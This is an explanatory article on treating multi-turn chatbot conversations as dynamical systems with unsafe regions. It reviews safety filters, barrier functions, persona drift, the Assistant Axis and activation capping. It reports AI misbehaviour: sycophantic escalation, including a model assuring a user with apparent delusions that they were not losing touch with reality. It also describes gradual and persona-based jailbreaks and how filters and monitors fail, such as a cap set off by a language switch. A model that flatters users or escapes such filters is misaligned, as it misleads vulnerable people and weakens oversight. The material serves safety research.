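# Treating multi-turn dialogue as a dynamical system with unsafe regions

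## Control theory and conversations: the basic ideas

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and chemical plants. Part of it covers how to keep a machine out of conditions that lead to a crash, whoever is operating it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to apply this part to conversations with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do so because some harms build up over several messages, and checking each message on its own can miss them.

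*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives an invented example in which a child tells an assistant that their parents are out and asks how to make popcorn. The assistant asks whether there is a microwave at home, tells the child to pour about a quarter of a cup of kernels into a bowl and cover it with a plate, and suggests microwaving it for four minutes. The child says thank you, but the microwave may already be on fire if the bowl is metal.

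The danger in this exchange comes from facts spread across different messages: the user is a child, is alone, and is about to microwave a bowl of unknown material. No single message contains a threat, a forbidden subject or anything else that a filter for harmful text would look for, and the word "metal" never appears. The reply that caused the trouble, "Take a bowl", came early and broke no rule when the assistant wrote it. But it left the child free to choose a metal bowl, which adding the word "microwave-safe" would have prevented. When Bajcsy and Fisac gave the whole exchange to GPT-4 and asked whether the user might have come to harm, its answer listed the material of the bowl, steam trapped under the plate and the cooking time. They offer this as an anecdote, but it shows that the information was available to a reader of the whole conversation.

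A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The transcript is everything said in the conversation so far, which the model takes as input for each reply.

### The vocabulary, on a car heading for a wall

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. Engineers start from the car's state, a description of the present that is enough to predict what happens next if future inputs are known. Here the state consists of the distance to the wall, d, and the speed, v. Distance alone is not enough, because at 45 metres from the wall a car travelling at 20 metres per second can still stop, while a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres and cannot.

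The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and input. For the car, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the pedals change the speed. Engineers divide the input into a control input and a disturbance. The control input is the part the safety designer chooses, which here is the braking that an automatic system applies. The disturbance is the part set by someone or something else, such as a gust of wind or a wet patch of road.

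The failure set consists of the states in which the harm has happened. For the car, these are the states with zero distance to the wall and a speed above zero. The unsafe region is a more useful concept. It contains the failure set and every state from which nothing can prevent failure any more. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs at least v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at that speed every distance below 40 metres is in the unsafe region. At 39 metres the car is undamaged, but the crash is already certain. In robotics, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes such a state as one from which the robot is doomed to fail despite its best efforts. The remaining states make up the safe set, from which some course of action avoids failure for good.

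Keeping a system in its safe set for good is the hard part. Engineers call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set when that set is forward invariant. The car's safe set is not forward invariant by itself, because a driver can leave it by keeping a foot on the accelerator, but it becomes forward invariant if the brakes come on in time.

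To know when "in time" is, the engineer wants a single number. A barrier function is a score over states whose sign separates safe from unsafe and which certifies that the system stays on the safe side. For the car it is

h = d − v²/(2a),

the distance that would be left over after the best possible stop. At 45 metres h is 5, at 40 metres it is 0, and at 30 metres it is −10. Full braking holds h constant, because the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink together. Two seconds after a car starts braking at 40 metres, it is 10 metres from the wall, doing 10 metres per second, and needs exactly 10 metres to stop. The plain distance d would not work as a barrier function. One metre from the wall at 20 metres per second, d is still positive, and no brake can keep it so.

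The mathematics is old. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that it is enough to look at the edge of the set: if h never falls at the points where h = 0, the system cannot cross. The modern form, which Ames and colleagues set out, covers the interior as well. It requires that in every state some available input satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, h may drop fast while it is large, must drop more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero may not drop at all. Take the simplest choice, α(h) = h, with time in seconds. At 60 metres the car has h = 20 and may lose 20 metres of it per second, which is precisely what it loses by coasting, so it need not brake yet. At 45 metres the permitted loss is only 5 metres per second, and the car has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. With a steeper α the braking starts later and comes on harder.

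A safety filter has three parts: a monitor, a fallback action, and a rule for switching to the fallback when the proposed action is unsafe. In the simplest filter for the car, the monitor computes the score h, and the filter switches to the fallback, full braking, when h reaches zero. It leaves the driver alone at 45 metres and brakes at 40. Ames and colleagues describe a gentler filter, which applies the input closest to the driver's own that satisfies the inequality above. Neither filter depends on the driver's skill. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a similar general result for people interacting with AI systems. The filtered system stays out of failure, whatever the main controller proposes, if the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, the interaction starts in a state where it would work, and the people involved behave within the limits the designer assumed.

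The size of the safe set depends on those conditions. If the car's only fallback is engine braking at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 100 metres, so the filter has to step in at that distance and the driver loses a good deal of freedom. A more pessimistic assumption about the disturbance also shrinks the safe set. If the road may be wet, and the designer assumes that the brakes then manage only 4 metres per second squared, the threshold moves from 40 metres to 50, and the car at 45 metres that looked safe is now in the unsafe region.

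The filter that waits until 40 metres must check continuously. If it checks once a second and lets the driver coast from 45 metres, the car will be at 25 metres by the next check, which is too late. A filter that works in steps has to predict where the proposed action will leave the system by the next check, and whether the fallback would still succeed from there. The same applies to a filter for conversations, which advance one turn at a time.

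### The proposed translation to dialogue

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the dynamics of an interaction in one line:

c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n)).

Here c(n) is the context at step n, meaning everything so far, a(n) is the model's reply, and ψ is the world's response, which in a chat is the user's next message being added to the transcript. Within each step there is a faster process, in which the model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have applied control theory to both processes, so a paper about barrier functions for language models can be about either the choice of the next token or the course of a whole conversation.

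Authors also disagree about whether the user or the model is the controller. The two take turns writing into the same transcript. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) points out that each new token comes from either the control input or the model, never both at once, unlike in most systems engineers study. One can therefore treat either party as the controller and the other as part of the system being controlled.

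*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) treats the user's message as the control input and the model's reply as the output. Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe chat as a human trying to control the model to obtain a given output, but they reverse the roles for robots, where the model controls its surroundings. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the model as the controller in chat as well. They model the user as the opposing player in a game and assume the worst user behaviour that the designer considers possible. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to agents, which are language models that act on a person's behalf, for example by making purchases.

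| | Car | User's message as input: Hu and colleagues | Model's reply as input: Bajcsy and Fisac, Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | A list of numbers summarising the turns so far | The model's internal representation of the interaction so far |
| Input | Braking | The user's next message | The model's next reply or action |
| Dynamics | Laws of motion | A neural network that predicts the next state from the current one and the new message | The reactions of the user and the world, and the model's updated representation |
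| Failure | Hitting the wall | A reply that breaks the safety rules | Injury, financial ruin or another serious harm |
| Filter | Brakes when h reaches zero | Stops messages likely to draw an unsafe reply | Replaces replies after which the fallback could no longer prevent harm |
| Fallback | Full braking | The message never reaches the model | A safer reply or a corrective action |

A safety designer's options depend on whether the user's message or the model's reply is treated as the system's input. Hu and colleagues treat the user's message as the input. The designer doesn't write that message, so their real control is a gate that lets a message through or blocks it. If the model's reply is the input, the designer can change its wording, for example from "take a bowl" to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

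Both camps want protection against every message a user might plausibly send. Hu and colleagues look for a set of safe replies such that if one reply is in the set, the next will be too, whatever reasonable message the user sends in between. Bajcsy and Fisac define their safe set as the states from which the AI has some way to behave that avoids failure under all human behaviour the designer allows for. They compute it from the smallest margin to failure that ever occurs if the AI does its best and the human does their worst. For the car, with no disturbance, this margin is h, the space left after full braking.

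The two camps also disagree about what a failure is. Hu and colleagues use a language model to score each reply, so they treat failure as a property of text. By that measure the popcorn conversation probably contains no failure, since none of the assistant's replies breaks a rule. Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, such as a shopping assistant letting the user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. They add that refusing, the usual fallback of chatbots, is not always safe, since an AI system that declines to steer a car already speeding towards an obstacle can cause the accident by doing nothing. But a chatbot seldom sees the outcomes of its replies, so Bajcsy and Fisac have the filter avoid an inferred failure set, the states in which the AI assesses that harm may have occurred.

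### Three failures that develop over many turns

Researchers have mostly been concerned with three kinds of problem. The first is drift, in which a model's behaviour gradually moves away from what was intended over a conversation, even without an attacker. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a summariser that slowly loses the tone its user asked for. The paper separates context drift, the loss of information from the conversation, from alignment drift, a departure from intended policies or values.

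A gradual jailbreak is an attempt to get forbidden content through a series of messages instead of one. Hu and colleagues describe the messages as shifting from harmless to harmful, so that a model that would refuse the final request if it came first may grant it after several turns.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. In sycophantic escalation, the model's agreement strengthens a user's belief, the user returns with a stronger version of it, and the model agrees again. This is an instance of the feedback loop central to Bajcsy and Fisac's theory, in which the AI's outputs change the person's behaviour, which in turn changes the AI's later outputs.

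### From controllability to dialogue filters

The first papers examined how far a language model can be steered. After users coaxed a popular chatbot into replies that readers found spooky or outrageous in early 2023, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether someone with the right prompts could bring such a system into any state they liked. They concluded that a skilled adversary could, but that designers could add safeguards, much as a robot's path planner keeps it away from obstacles. In October 2023 Bhargava and colleagues tested how strongly short prompts can change a model's next word. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, turned the obstacle comparison into a working method in August 2024, treating the model as a vehicle and the text as its path. Their barrier function scores the text after each candidate token, and the filter removes the candidates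 that would lower the score too quickly. They tried it on Llama 3, aiming to keep its text positive in tone. Bajcsy and Fisac had published their broader programme for human–AI safety filters that May. Filters for whole dialogues came next. The neural barrier function of Hu and colleagues, which screens user messages, appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in a journal in February 2026. Pandya and colleagues presented ReGuard, which corrects an agent's actions, in October 2025. By August 2026 *TRACE* (2026), a study of a rival defence, had compared its defence with the neural barrier function, which it described as the closest published defence of its kind with released code. That same month Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, turned to lower bounds on the probability that a conversation stays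 safe for a given number of turns while an adversary picks the user's messages. Work on single replies has also continued. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading and writing text, and Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require the text to stay a fixed distance inside the edge of the safe set.

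## What the state of a conversation is

A description of the present is a state only if learning more about the past cannot improve the prediction. The car's distance and speed meet this condition because how the car got there doesn't affect the braking. The four main candidates for a conversation's state are the transcript, a numerical summary of its meaning, the model's activations, and the user's intentions and beliefs.

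### The transcript

For the model's half of the conversation, the transcript qualifies as a state because a language model with fixed weights computes the probabilities of its next token only from the text it is given. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dynamical system whose state is the context window, the recent text that the model can read. At each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one joins at the end. If a conversation outgrows the window, the state is the part that still fits, and the opening turns stop affecting the model's output unless something later repeats them.

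The transcript is the full state only for a model without outside memory or tools. If an assistant keeps notes about its user between conversations, two identical transcripts can lead to different replies because the notes differ. If it searches the web, the results depend on what is online that day. The transcript also describes the state of the model but not of the user, whose next message depends on things they never typed.

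Using the whole transcript as the state is impractical because there are too many possible transcripts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and every turn makes the transcript longer. Beyond the first message or two, almost every transcript occurs only once. A researcher can rerun a model on the same transcript as often as they like, but the person who wrote it continued it only once, so the researcher can't count how often that conversation becomes unsafe. To learn anything general, researchers have to group transcripts that tend to continue in similar ways, which means summarising them.

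The crudest summary of a conversation keeps only the latest message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) studied 8,133 real conversations and found that the final message contained about a third of the content words the user had used. In nearly half of the conversations, this summary would lose some explicit part of the request that appeared only in earlier turns.

### A summary made of embeddings

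An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Anyone who can read the transcript can compute one. Hu and colleagues' neural barrier function, for example, uses a state of 768 numbers derived from embeddings. Such a state has a fixed size, and two conversations with no sentences in common can still have similar states, so what happened in one is evidence about the other.

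Whether a summary is good enough to be a state can be put exactly. Let s(n) be the summary computed from the transcript c(n), and m(n) the user's next message. The summary is a state if

P(s(n+1) | s(n), m(n)) = P(s(n+1) | c(n), m(n)),

that is, if the full transcript predicts the next summary no better than the current summary does. For safety it must also predict harm as well as the transcript does, and here embeddings are a risk. "Take a bowl" and "take a microwave-safe bowl" mean nearly the same thing, and an embedding will probably place them close together, though the missing word is the one that might start a fire.

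Some researchers compress the state further, into a single number. *SPASM* (2026), which simulates characters in long dialogues, puts the same questions to a character before and during a conversation, embeds the answers as lists of numbers, and defines drift as the cosine distance (a measure of the angle) between the later list and the first. This distance is easy to plot turn by turn, but it doesn't show the direction of the drift, so a character who has grown more cautious can have the same score as one who has grown more reckless.

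### Activations

The model computes its activations from the transcript, so in principle they contain no information beyond what is in the transcript and the weights. Chat services rely on this when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the service usually recreates the activations almost exactly by running the transcript through the same model again, instead of copying the stored ones. A different model given the same transcript would produce different activations.

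Activations contain the transcript as the model has already interpreted it. If the model has inferred that the user is a child, a simple calculation on its activations may reveal this, whereas someone with only the text has to make the inference again. But activations are not compact. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens. Each channel carries 128 numbers, which comes to about 8 million numbers for a hundred tokens of text.

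Only whoever runs a model can read its internal activations. That is the provider for a commercial chatbot, and anyone with the hardware for a model with public weights. A provider could show users information about the activations, and *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested this. A display that changed over the conversation helped people judge a chatbot's overall behaviour better than a static one did. People found role-playing chatbots harder to predict than ordinary assistants, and the role-playing chatbots' internal scores also changed more from turn to turn.

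Engineers call a system observable if its outputs are enough to work out its state. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for language models that process only text. After the model has written t tokens, an observer knows the last t entries of its window, and after a full window's worth, the observer knows all of it. If the opening text is also visible, the observer knows the whole state from the start. The result no longer holds if there is a hidden system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the conversation), because several different internal histories can then produce the same visible words. An outside auditor who reads only the chat may therefore be unable to recover the state, even with a copy of the model.

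### What the user wants and believes

Suppose two people ask a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous in combination. One is filling a pill box for an elderly parent and the other wants to hurt someone. If they type the same words, their transcripts, embeddings and activations are the same, so a filter that uses only these has to treat both people alike, however much computing power it has. Its designers can assume the worse intent, as Bajcsy and Fisac do, but then the carer may not get an answer.

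Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, studied how much users leave unsaid. They asked 1,058 people to do everyday tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models, and to note privately why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. One user opened with a question about preparing for a trip that seemed routine, but their note showed that they were an inexperienced traveller and anxious. The model replied with a standard checklist. The user privately found it generic and thought it overlooked the conference they were travelling to, but did not say so in their next message.

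Across 10,174 such notes, the users' thoughts differed in meaning from their messages, and leading models were poor at inferring those thoughts from the conversation. Giving the notes to a model that predicts what users do next improved its predictions by a relative 41.7%. The transcript therefore fails the test for a state of the user and model together, because information outside it improves the forecast. The volunteers had no reason to hide their aims, whereas someone planning harm would be unlikely to write it down for a researcher, so the transcript probably leaves out more where safety is at stake. Users' beliefs are hidden in the same way, which matters most when a model keeps agreeing with them.

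### The Assistant Axis

A researcher who can read a model's activations still has to reduce them to a smaller state. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) reduces them to one number, and is the best test so far of whether such a small state can be useful. A chat model can play many characters, and training makes the helpful assistant its default. The number measures how close the model is to that default.

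Lu and colleagues computed it for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive, they wrote five instructions telling the model to play it, and combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. This gave 1,200 replies per role, and they collected another 1,200 from the model as itself. They used a second language model to check which replies were in character. For each role, they then averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of the accepted replies, which gave one vector (a long list of numbers) per role.

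A standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most, principal component analysis, showed that between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the differences among the roles. The leading direction was much the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts lay towards one end, reviewers and consultants towards the other, and the model's default self sat almost at the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference of averages:

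v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles).

The model's position at any moment is the projection ⟨h, v⟩ of its current activations h onto this axis. A high value means assistant-like.

One coordinate leaves out most of the variation in a model's activations. In nearly 19,000 ordinary chat replies, even the whole space of roles explained only 19% to 34% of that variation, depending on the model. The rest presumably reflects the replies' subject and wording. But the axis still affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations towards the assistant end, models gave fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that tell them to play a villain. Pushing the other way made models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories.

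The experiment tracked how the position moves over a conversation, with other models playing the user. It covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussion about AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each. In coding and writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual assistant range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophy about AI, they moved steadily away from that range and ended far lower. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but no real users took part.

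Position matters for safety only if it helps predict harm. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role instructions with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 first turns, spread widely along the axis. They followed each with 440 harmful requests in the second turn. Position in turn one correlated with the rate of harmful replies in turn two at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end. Far from it, the character mattered more than the distance. The angel and the demon were about equally far out, but the demon complied more often. Keeping to the assistant end is therefore a cautious rule that also excludes many harmless states. The positions in this experiment came from instructions to play a role, not from gradual drift over many turns.

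### Does the position carry over from turn to turn?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before. This is the most awkward finding for the dynamical view. They embedded 15,000 user messages from the simulated conversations and used each embedding to predict the model's position in the reply that followed and the change in position since its previous reply. The embeddings predicted the position well, with R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77, but hardly predicted the change, with R² of about 0.10.

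Let p(n) be the position in reply n and m(n) the message it answers. If the model behaved like the car, each message would give it a push from wherever it was:

p(n) = p(n−1) + g(m(n)).

The message would then predict the change. Lu and colleagues' reading is closer to

p(n) = g(m(n)),

where each message sets the position afresh, as a dial sets the volume of a radio. For a safety filter the difference is large. The car's speed gives warning, since it takes seconds to change. A position that works like a dial gives none, because one message can take the model from the safe end to the other end whatever came before. There would be a number to monitor, but hardly any dynamics to predict.

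Lu and colleagues caution that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. A question about test coverage, for example, shows that the whole conversation has been about code, where the position was high all along, so part of what the message seems to explain may be due to the history. The low figure for the change is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even with a perfect dial, the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest would explain half as much of the change as of the position, roughly 25% to 40%. Messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, which would lower the figure further. The regression does count against pure pushing, but it cannot distinguish a dial from a mixture in which the position moves part of the way from its previous value towards the one the message indicates.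 Distinguishing them would require predicting the position from the message and the previous position together, and Lu and colleagues used the message alone.

One of their case studies suggests a mixture. When a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, its position dropped at once. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and it took several of these requests for the position to climb back into the assistant range. Qwen had answered the earlier harmful questions in every rerun, but it refused the next one in half of them.

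Beckmann and Butlin tested for memory more directly, on the same axis and the same Qwen model. They took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as a conscious being, kept the text unchanged, and moved only the stored activations from the model's own past replies, by about 15% along the axis. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original activations and a language model all ten times with the altered ones. On twelve further questions, the alteration lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character). The text and the latest message were the same in both conditions, so a pure dial cannot explain the difference. The experiment was small, using a single conversation, and they call it preliminary. It does not show how strong the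 effect is in ordinary chats.

Larger experiments on behaviour also find memory, though not in every case. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user reveal more or less about themselves over a conversation, then gave four models test messages that were equally personal after different histories. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons, most often in whether the model accepted the user's account or challenged it. When a user said they were concentrating on work and climbing, Qwen praised this as a sensible way to manage their energy after one history, but after a more painful one interpreted it as a shield against their real feelings. In another test, the user confided something painful and then returned to small talk. Of 38 effects present at the start of the small talk, 30 were still detectable four turns later, at a median of 58% of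 their original size. If they faded at a steady rate, they would lose about 13% per turn. Control engineers would hope for this kind of memory, which builds up with exposure and decays.

The memory is not always weighted towards recent turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece and replayed them with the same user messages, but with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The tasks covered areas such as coding, mathematics and database queries, not safety. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, half of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures.

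Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The outcome improved for 32% of the positions, got worse for 11% and stayed the same for the rest. Rerunning 40 of the conversations without edits showed that a fresh attempt alone did not account for the gains. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, so a summary that weights turns by recency would miss some of the replies that decide the outcome. Li and colleagues also looked inside one model for a sign that marks these replies, but found none that worked across tasks.

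### Capping the position

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the position. At each token it replaces the activations h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the floor and v now has length one. Suppose that τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 7, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3 units of v, which brings the position back to exactly 10. All other directions stay as they were.

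Lu and colleagues set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the positions in the 912,000 replies collected to map the roles, which is close to the average for the default assistant. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four capability tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall, and a few rose slightly. They chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

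They also replayed whole conversations with the cap in place. In one, a user who had become convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality, but with the cap it hedged and steered them towards healthier behaviour. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the replay does not show how a real person would have answered the capped replies or where the conversation would have gone.

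In control theory terms, capping forces the region above the floor to be forward invariant. Nobody has shown that this region is a safe set, and about 40% of the harmful replies to the jailbreaks remained. Capping also doesn't model dynamics. It corrects the current activations whenever they fall too low, without predicting where the conversation is heading or whether a safer reply now would prevent trouble three turns later. In the popcorn conversation, the assistant is helpful and in character throughout, so a cap would most likely leave "take a bowl" unchanged.

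Later work has confirmed the axis but narrowed the claims it supports. *Social Priors* (2026) found that versions of Qwen retrained to hold different attitudes towards people had all moved away from the assistant end, the antisocial one furthest. Capping them left the trained attitudes unchanged, so their position on the axis reflected the change but did not produce the behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant persona.

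The most thorough check is by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. In November 2026 they recomputed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, where 1 means the same direction. In other languages, the similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise is unlikely to explain these differences, since two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web tended to differ more from English, although Chinese, which has plenty, was an exception.

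Yoo and colleagues then found that the model's ordinary, unprovoked behaviour lies above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore alter the model's normal replies to harmless questions in those 30 languages, most of all in the ones with the least text, but not in English. A user who switched from English to Swahili halfway through a conversation could set off the cap without changing what they were asking for.

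## How conversations drift without an attacker

Even without an attacker, small departures from the intended behaviour might accumulate, so that any conversation goes wrong if it lasts long enough. They might instead level off at an equilibrium, where the tendencies to rise and fall balance. Or conversations that begin in different places might settle into the same region, called an attractor.

Early evidence suggested that drift accumulates over a conversation. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found significant drift from their instructions within eight rounds. They suspected that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which several kinds of model also followed instructions less well as conversations got longer.

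### Drift as distance from a reference model

In October 2025 Dongre and colleagues argued that drift levels off. They gave a tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to what comes next. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for a continuation y, p(y) is the reference's, and the sum runs over all continuations. Suppose there are only two, and the reference gives each 50% while the tested model gives them 80% and 20%. Then D = 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the models agree completely, D is zero. It becomes large when the tested model favours continuations that the reference considers very unlikely.

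They describe how D changes from turn t to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift, η is bounded noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, it pulls D towards an equilibrium.

In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. The user asked for a more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and pushed harder over time. Each run lasted eight turns, and some runs included reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6. The other experiment used τ-bench, a test of customer service for shops and airlines. The tested models played the customer, so any drift was in a simulated user rather than an assistant.

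In both experiments the divergence fluctuated within a band and did not climb steadily. To estimate its equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next,

ΔD = a + bD,

which crosses zero at D = −a/b. They took a negative b as the sign of a restoring force, since it means that high values tend to fall. In the rewriting task the estimated equilibrium of Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B it went the other way, from 14.8 to 15.7. Reminders looked more reliable in the customer-service test, where they lowered the average divergence of all three tested models, by 6% to 12%.

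### What a negative slope can show

A bag holds three slips numbered 10, 15 and 20. Each turn, someone draws a slip at random, notes its number D and puts it back. Each draw is independent of the last, so nothing pulls the numbers toward 15. Yet because the next draw always averages 15, the change ΔD averages −5 after a 20 and +5 after a 10. The fitted line is therefore ΔD = 15 − D, with slope b = −1 and an "equilibrium" of 15.

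For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, Dongre and colleagues obtained ΔD = 15.5 − 1.05D, which is almost the line that independent draws would produce. With independent draws, the line would account for half of the variation in ΔD, because the last draw and the next one contribute equally to each change. The reported share was 49%. Three of the six published fits have a slope b within 0.05 of −1.

The slope b can still be informative, because 1 + b is the share of a departure from equilibrium that remains at the next turn. Kwok and colleagues found that the effects of personal disclosure faded by about 13% per turn, which would give a b of −0.13. When b is −1, none of the departure remains. This case matches the dial in the previous section, where each message sets the level afresh and there is no restoring force.

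The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders gives a b of −2.44, so 1 + b is −1.44, and a departure from equilibrium would change sign and grow by 44% every turn. In Dongre and colleagues' model, 17.6 is therefore an unstable equilibrium, so it is weak evidence that reminders lowered a stable level from 20.4.

The fits also rest on very little data. The reported rank correlations between D and ΔD are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be for seven pairs of untied numbers, so Dongre and colleagues probably fitted each line to the seven changes in a single eight-turn curve. In samples this small, even a random walk, which has no equilibrium, usually gives a negative b. The fit for GPT-4.1 is also doubtful. That model is compared with itself, so its divergence should be close to zero, and the paper reports a value below 0.05, but the fitted equilibrium is 1.8.

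The evidence against a steady climb is stronger than the evidence for a restoring force, but it covers only about eight to ten turns. In the rewriting task, all the models changed their behaviour at the eighth and last turn, which Dongre and colleagues attribute to the instructions becoming irreconcilable. Drift does not always level off, either. Lu and colleagues saw models keep moving away from their usual persona in therapy-like conversations of up to 15 turns. Behaviour may also change abruptly. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a mathematical model from George Washington University that aims to predict when locally run AI models tip into bad behaviour mid-conversation. A line fitted to the stable turns before such a tipping point would not predict it.

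### Where conversations between models end up

The best-known candidate for an attractor appeared in 2025, when Anthropic let copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to spirals of gratitude, then something like spiritual bliss. When the models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, according to a passage quoted in the magazine Nautilus. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the bliss.

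Later models' conversations end differently. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Models talking to themselves still fall into loops, but the loops differ between generations, so a map of one model's attractors may not apply to its successor. The lack of a task probably contributes, since some pairs began by inventing a small project and abandoned it within a few turns.

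*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, June 2026) reports on 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One side supported a proposal and the other opposed it, and each model debated either a copy of itself or a different model. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, which leaves mostly differences of manner and approach.

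Debates between copies of the same model started in a region shared by all the models, then moved into a different region for each model. Similar regions appeared when Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles, and when they repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds. To measure the separation, they took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping count a region as separate if its score is above 1.

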